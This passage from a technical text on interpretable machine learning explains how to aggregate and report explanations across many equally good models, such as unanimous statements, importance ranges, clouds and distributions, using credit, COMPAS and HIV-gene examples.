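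This search is easy for linear formulas, but for trees it is usually too large to complete, so algorithms take shortcuts. The algorithm for artificial representative trees, for example, chooses one split at a time, and Mairhöfer and colleagues note that it can miss the best tree overall. It also doesn't directly optimise the match with the forest's predictions, so the finished tree may fall outside the tolerance.

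Alternatively, the analyst can train a single new model of the allowed class on the ensemble's outputs. This is often called distillation. Born-again trees, introduced in the section on voting, have the same purpose. Mairhöfer and colleagues call the method oracle coaching and apply it to several kinds of tree. For classification, they found that CART and CTree were useful alternatives to the best rule-extraction method. CART tends to favour features with many possible split points, because each one is another chance to improve the fit, so it might choose a detailed savings balance over an equally informative yes-or-no record. CTree reduces this bias by using a statistical test to choose the feature before it chooses the split point.

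A good match with the ensemble doesn't guarantee a good match with the network. Write $D_{\bar g}(g)$ for the average squared difference between the new surrogate $g$ and the mean model. Then

$$\sqrt{D(g)}\;\le\;\sqrt{D_{\bar g}(g)}+\sqrt{D(\bar g)} .$$

Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, the mean model's mismatch with the network is 0.0025, and the new tree's mismatch with the mean model is 0.0064. Both mismatches are within the tolerance, but the tree's mismatch with the network could be as high as $(0.08+0.05)^2=0.0169$, so the analyst must test the new tree against the network itself.

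Distillation may also bring back the arbitrary choice that led the analyst to combine explanations. If half of the surrogates split on income and half on savings, a single-split tree trained on their average can split on only one of them, and retraining it on slightly different data may change which one. A tree with more splits can use both features but is harder to read.

### Adopting the mean model

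The analyst can also keep the whole ensemble, test its mean model against the network and explain that model. The averaged SHAP attributions are then exact for the mean model, and importance scores computed on the ensemble can be more accurate than scores averaged across its members.

If the method returns the mean model itself, the explanation is true of that model but may still be false of the network. In the two-copy example, the members (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (0.4, 0.6) have a mean model with weights (0.47, 0.53). Raising $x_1$ alone by 1 raises the mean model's output by 0.47, but it raises the network's output by 1. If a lender replaces the network with the mean model, applicants receive the exact reasons for its decisions, but if the network still makes the decisions, the mean model is just another surrogate.

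The main cost is simplicity. Kronziel and colleagues used a score that combines prediction error with a penalty for the total number of end points in the trees:

$$n\log(\text{MSE})+4\Bigl(\sum_{j}M_j+1\Bigr)\log n .$$

Here $n$ is the number of test cases, MSE is the mean squared prediction error on them, and $M_j$ is the number of end points in tree $j$. Lower scores are better. With 1,000 test cases, adding a tree with eight end points improves the score only if it reduces the error by about 20%. In the simulations and on most of the real data sets, the score generally got worse as the number of trees increased, even though the predictions improved. The size of the penalty is a convention and doesn't measure how well people understand the trees, which Kronziel and colleagues say would require user studies.

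### Checking a finished aggregate

An analyst may receive an aggregate that someone else computed, such as the average (0.47, 0.53) from the three members of the two-copy example. Three checks help establish what it describes.

The analyst should first search the allowed class for a valid model with exactly the aggregate explanation. Here the weights sum to 1, so a faithful linear surrogate with these weights exists. If the class is too large to search completely, a failed search doesn't prove that no such model exists.

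The next check is to turn the aggregate into separate statements and count the members for which each one holds. Finally, the analyst should test the statements by changing one feature at a time and running the network. The table gives the results of both checks:

| Statement suggested by the average | Members for which it holds | True of the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Raising both columns by 1 raises the output by 1 | 3 of 3 | yes |
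| Raising $x_1$ alone raises the output | 2 of 3 | yes |
| Raising $x_2$ alone raises the output | 2 of 3 | no |
| Raising either column alone raises the output | 1 of 3 | no |
| $x_2$ has a larger effect than $x_1$ | 2 of 3 | no |

The second and third statements each hold for two members, but only (0.4, 0.6) satisfies both, so the analyst must count combined statements separately. The last statement holds for most members but is false of the network. The average also gets the size of the effects wrong. It predicts a rise of 0.47 when $x_1$ alone rises by 1, but the network's output rises by 1, and the members' outputs change by 2, −1 and 0.4.

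If the two columns can never differ in practice, the analyst should keep the first statement and drop the ones about changing one column alone. Changing one input at a time can also miss combined effects. With the three credit records, for example, the analyst has to correct two records at once to tell the OR rule from the majority rule.

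## Reporting agreement, ranges and distributions

Researchers who count the models for which a statement holds must still decide how many are enough. Laberge and colleagues require every valid model to agree, including models that nobody trained, and report only the statements that pass this test. Other researchers report the range of scores that valid models give a feature, or how often each score occurs. These reports show the reader some of the disagreement, which returning a single model does not.

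### Statements true of every valid model

For one prediction, Laberge and colleagues test three kinds of statement: whether the output is above or below the background average, whether a feature's attribution is positive or negative, and which of two features has the larger attribution in absolute value. They compare two features only if all valid models agree on the sign of each.

Statements that pass hold for every valid model, so they cannot contradict each other. The contradictory answers about income and debt could not both pass, because "does not use both" is false for surrogate A. The rankings cannot form a cycle either, because a model that ranks feature 1 above 2 and 2 above 3 also ranks 1 above 3. The result is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unordered.

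Pairwise rankings reported at a 90% agreement threshold may not be transitive. If 90% of models rank feature 1 above feature 2 and 90% rank feature 2 above feature 3, as few as 80% may rank feature 1 above feature 3, so the report would omit a ranking that follows from the other two. With ten features, the reported rankings can even form a cycle. If ten models share one circular order but each starts at a different feature, each step around the circle holds in nine of the ten models.

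Laberge and colleagues also argue that if 999 models agree and one disagrees, that one model is enough to cast doubt on the claim, because it is also a good model. If it fits worse than the others, a slightly lower tolerance would exclude it.

Their experiment with five networks, introduced earlier, shows the difference in practice. The target was $-8\cos(x_1-x_2)\cos(x_1+x_2)+1.5x_3$ plus a little noise, and a fourth feature had no effect. They explained the prediction for an input where all four features equal $\pi/2$:

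| Feature | Averaged attribution | Mean rank (higher is more important) | Statements on which all five networks agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 4.65 | 2.8 | positive, larger than $x_3$ |
| $x_1$ | 3.90 | 2.2 | positive, larger than $x_3$ |
| $x_3$ | 2.23 | 1.0 | positive |
| $x_4$ | −0.15 | 0.0 | none reported, because the signs differ |

Both averages rank $x_2$ above $x_1$, but the partial order leaves this symmetrical pair unordered because one network ranks them the other way. The remaining statements are still based on only five networks, and a sixth might contradict one of them.

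One valid model with the opposite order is enough to leave a pair of features unordered, but this does not mean the two matter equally. A DASH tie instead depends on the average gap between their scores.

By Laberge and colleagues' Proposition 6, if all the members are valid, every order in the partial ranking also holds in the averaged attributions, as it does in the mean ranks. For mean ranks, a feature that never ranks below another cannot have a lower average rank. For averaged attributions, the proof needs the members to agree on signs, because when all of a feature's attributions have the same sign, the size of their average equals the average of their sizes.

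The proposition guarantees that the partial order never contradicts either average, but its statements may still be false of the network, because the network may lie outside the allowed class. If the class in the two-copy example contained only formulas in $x_1$, every valid model would ignore $x_2$, even if the network used it.

### What unanimity costs

Raising the tolerance admits more models, which can only remove statements. To measure the loss, Laberge and colleagues define the utility of a tolerance as the share of possible statements that survive. With $d$ features, a full explanation of one case has $d$ signs and $d(d-1)/2$ comparisons, so for $N$ cases

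$$u(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{number of statements kept}}{N\,d(d+1)/2}.$$

In the credit example, the surrogates were $g_w=w\,x_1+(2-w)\,x_2$. Take an unusual applicant with an income of 2 and deposits of 1, and a background of zeros. The attributions are $2w$ for income and $2-w$ for deposits:

| Tolerance | Weights $w$ that pass | Statements that hold for all of them | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
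| 0.001 | 0.68 to 1.32 | both attributions are positive, and income's is larger | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.29 to 1.71 | both attributions are positive | 2/3 |
| 0.01 | 0 to 2 | none | 0 |

At the widest tolerance, one surrogate ignores income and another ignores deposits, so neither attribution is positive in every model.

Laberge and colleagues plot utility against tolerance and look for a point after which small increases remove few statements. For surrogates, analysts should set the tolerance according to the fidelity they require. An analyst who lowers the tolerance until interesting statements appear is choosing models in order to get an explanation.

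In one application, they fitted additive models to house prices and counted a model as valid if its error was at most $200 above the lowest achievable. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, the valid models' predictions ranged from $40,000 to $83,000, but all of them agreed that the low overall quality and the small first floor lowered the price most. The best model also gave the missing garage a clearly negative attribution, but other valid models disagreed about its sign, so the reported explanation leaves it out.

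For census data on income, Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 trees and considered every forest that averages at least 798 of them. The utility was 0.54, so all these forests agreed on more than half of the possible statements. Some of this agreement is built in, because any two such forests share at least 596 trees. Laberge and colleagues didn't check smaller forests, which may also be within the tolerance.

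A third application used surrogates in the strict sense, fitted to the scores of COMPAS, a tool that predicts recidivism. It compared a 22-year-old Black defendant with no prior offences and a COMPAS score of 6 out of 10 to a 54-year-old white defendant with three prior offences and a score of 3. The surrogate with the lowest loss attributed part of the gap to race. Others, with a loss at most 2% higher, gave race a negative attribution, so no statement about its sign held for all of them. Age had the largest attribution in every surrogate, and it was always positive.

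Laberge and colleagues' analysis, which they call a proof of concept, is weak evidence about COMPAS itself. The surrogates had a typical error of about 2.1 points and used seven features, whereas COMPAS uses 137. Laberge and colleagues have no method yet for checking all valid neural networks, and suggest training a few that are as different as possible.

### Ranges for one feature at a time

A range keeps information that unanimous statements discard, namely how far the models differ. Fisher and colleagues define model class reliance as the lowest and highest model reliance of any valid model on a feature:

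$$\Bigl[\min_{g\in\mathcal R(\varepsilon)} MR(g),\ \max_{g\in\mathcal R(\varepsilon)} MR(g)\Bigr].$$

A model that ignores the feature scores 1. If the lower end of the range is well above 1, every valid model relies on the feature. If the upper end is close to 1, none relies on it much. A range from 1 to 5 shows that one valid model relies on the feature and another does not, which an average of 3 would hide.

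Fisher and colleagues applied the ranges to COMPAS and concluded that race, sex and their unmeasured proxies were probably not the dominant factors in its scores. This conclusion depends on the assumption about their model class described earlier. They can compute the ranges for linear and kernel models, but not for neural networks.

Reporting a separate range for each weight can mislead readers about which combinations of weights are faithful. In the two-copy example, the weights of a faithful linear surrogate sum to 1, so without a limit on their size the ranges would be infinite. Suppose the allowed class restricts each weight to between −1 and 2. Each weight then takes every value in that range in some faithful surrogate. A reader who sees only the two ranges would think the weights (2, 2) and (0, 0) were also possible, but the first pair gives four times the network's output and the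 second always gives zero.

The second mistake matters more in practice. If the ranges for income and deposits both include zero, a lender may conclude that it can stop collecting either one, and then stop collecting both.

### Keeping the combinations

Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, keep each valid model's scores together. Their variable importance cloud is the set of complete score lists, one for each valid model. For the two-copy surrogates, with both columns of variance 1, these are some of the points in the cloud of permutation importance scores:

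| Weights | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 2 | 8 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 8 | 2 |

Each score ranges from 0 to 8, but the cloud is a curve that contains neither (0, 0) nor (8, 8). Between (0, 2) and (2, 0), one score rises as the other falls, so the columns can replace each other.

Dong and Rudin illustrate the idea with a thought experiment about reoffending. Suppose that past crimes alone predict new ones, but that courts are more likely to convict people who are young or Black, so age and race carry some of the same information as a criminal record. Good models might then rely mainly on race, on age or on the record. The cloud would show that race is important only when the other two are not, which a single model that relies on race would not show.

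A cloud with more than three features is hard to draw, so Dong and Rudin plot it for two features at a time. These plots can lose part of the dependence among the features' scores. Suppose three credit records are identical and each faithful rule uses exactly one of them. For any two records, some rule ignores both, so all three plots contain the point where both scores are zero, even though no faithful rule ignores all three records.

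Dong and Rudin set the tolerance as a percentage above the lowest loss. This doesn't suit surrogates that can match the network exactly, because their lowest loss is zero, which makes the tolerance zero too.

They also suggest using the cloud to choose a slightly less accurate model that does not rely on race or gender. That makes sense for a model that will make the decisions. But a surrogate that ignores race can be faithful to a network that uses it, so choosing such a surrogate would hide the network's use of race from an auditor.

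In *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021) adapt the variable importance cloud to Shapley-based importance, pooling information across good models. An analyst still has to check any single pooled score like any other aggregate.

### Distributions of importance

A single unusual model can set one end of a range, however many typical models there are. The range can also change when the data change slightly. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* resampled a data set of 124 cases 500 times and found all the good small decision trees for each resample. The number of good trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. For one feature, the range of importance was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would conclude from the first range that good models can do without the feature, and from the second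 that they all need it.

Their remedy is to compute, for each resample, the share of good models that give feature $j$ an importance of at most $k$, and to average the shares:

$$RID_j(k)=\mathbb E_b\left[\frac{\bigl|\{g\in\mathcal R_b:\phi_j(g)\le k\}\bigr|}{|\mathcal R_b|}\right].$$

Here $\mathcal R_b$ is the set of good models for resample $b$, and $\phi_j$ is any importance score. Each resample counts equally, however many good models it has. If 3 of 4 good trees ignore a feature in one resample and 10 of 100 do in another, the result is the average of 75% and 10%, or 42.5%. Pooling all 104 trees would give 12.5%. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends the method because importance scores can change when an analyst replaces a single observation.

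The researchers tested the method on four simulated processes. It perfectly separated relevant features from irrelevant ones, as did four of the other methods. Its intervals, computed from one data set, contained the true process's importance scores in 500 new data sets 95% of the time, while every competing method almost always missed at least one feature. On the processes with noise, intervals from independent data sets had a median overlap of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance and importance clouds.

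The theory behind these results assumes that models with nearly the same loss as the true process also have nearly the same feature importances. Identical columns violate this assumption, as the permutation scores in the two-copy example showed. The simulated features were apparently independent, so the tests don't cover this case.

In a case study, the researchers looked for genes that predict whether an infected cell has a high level of HIV RNA. They used 14,614 cells and the 100 most predictive variables. LINC00486, which no earlier study had linked to HIV, had a 78.4% probability of having an importance above zero, the highest of any variable. Three other genes near the top have known links to the virus.

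The figures don't support the paper's claim of strong evidence that good models need LINC00486. By the method's count, about a fifth of the good trees do not benefit from the gene. The gene's model class reliance range included zero in 96.2% of the resamples, so in nearly all of them at least one good tree did not rely on it. The 78.4% is a share of good small trees, not the probability that the gene affects HIV.

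Such shares depend on which models the class contains. With one credit record in the data, every faithful one-feature rule uses it. If the analyst adds two copies of it, only a third of the faithful rules use the original, so the probability that it matters falls from 100% to 33%. A low probability can therefore mean that a feature is useless or that it is replaceable. The method also gives a separate distribution for each feature, so a reader can't tell that every faithful rule uses exactly one of the three records.

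An analyst can avoid the part of a surrogate's instability that comes from a small sample by having the network label more inputs, up to as many as its owner will run.

### Averaged curves and their bands

The Rashomon partial dependence profile in *Beyond the Single-Best Model* is an averaged curve with a band around it. Each model's curve is an average of its outputs, so averaging the curves gives exactly the mean model's curve, just as averaging SHAP values gives the mean model's SHAP values.

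The researchers construct the band by repeatedly resampling the good models, averaging the curves in each resample and keeping the middle 95% of the averages at every point. The band therefore shows how uncertain the average is, not how much the models differ. Suppose that at some value of a feature, the curves of 50 models have a height of 1 and those of another 50 have a height of −1. The average is 0 and the band runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, so none of the 100 curves lies inside it there.

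The researchers tested the method on 35 data sets, with at most about 20 models for each. They counted a model as good if its error was at most 5% above the best model's. In most cases, the band contained less than 70% of the best model's curve, and this coverage fell as the share of good models rose, with a correlation of −0.53. They conclude that more diversity among good models makes explanations less reliable.

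The band's construction may explain much of this pattern. With two good models, a quarter of the resamples contain only the first model and a quarter only the second, so the band spans both curves and must include the best model's. With three, each model is the only one in 3.7% of resamples, which is enough for the same result. With four, the figure is 0.4%, and the band becomes narrower than the spread of the curves. The published results fit this closely. Coverage was at least 96% in all seven data sets listed with two or three good models, and between 14% and 84% in those listed with four or more.

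A later paper, *Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles* (2026), tests the averaged curve against known answers, using three invented formulas at three noise levels each. For numerical outcomes, the averaged curve was closer to the true curve than the best model's curve was in all nine settings (median distance 0.150 versus 0.218). The advantage nearly disappeared in one setting (0.109 versus 0.111), and for yes-or-no outcomes it was small in several. These results support averaging for estimating the process that generated the data. However, the features in the formulas were again apparently independent, so there were few interchangeable features on which the models could differ.

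### One set of surrogates, five reports

The two-copy surrogates, with weights between −1 and 2 that sum to 1, show what a reader can take from each kind of report. For the distribution and the average, the table counts all values of the first weight equally:

| Report | Result | Mistake that a reader could make |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous statements | no sign or order for either column | thinking that neither column matters |
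| Separate ranges | each weight lies between −1 and 2 | thinking that a faithful surrogate could ignore both columns |
| Cloud | every pair of weights in the class that sums to 1 | thinking that training returns all the pairs equally often |
| Separate distributions | each weight is positive in two thirds of the surrogates | multiplying the shares and concluding that both are positive in 44%, when the true figure is 33% |
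| Average with a band | 0.5 for each weight | thinking that most surrogates have weights near 0.5 |

Every surrogate still agrees on the effect of raising both columns together, so the unanimous report need not be empty. But signs and pairwise orders alone cannot express this agreement, so someone has to think of testing for it.

The network's own weights, (1, 0), are in the cloud and within both ranges. With 300 surrogates, the band around the average would run from about 0.4 to 0.6, and both weights would lie outside it.
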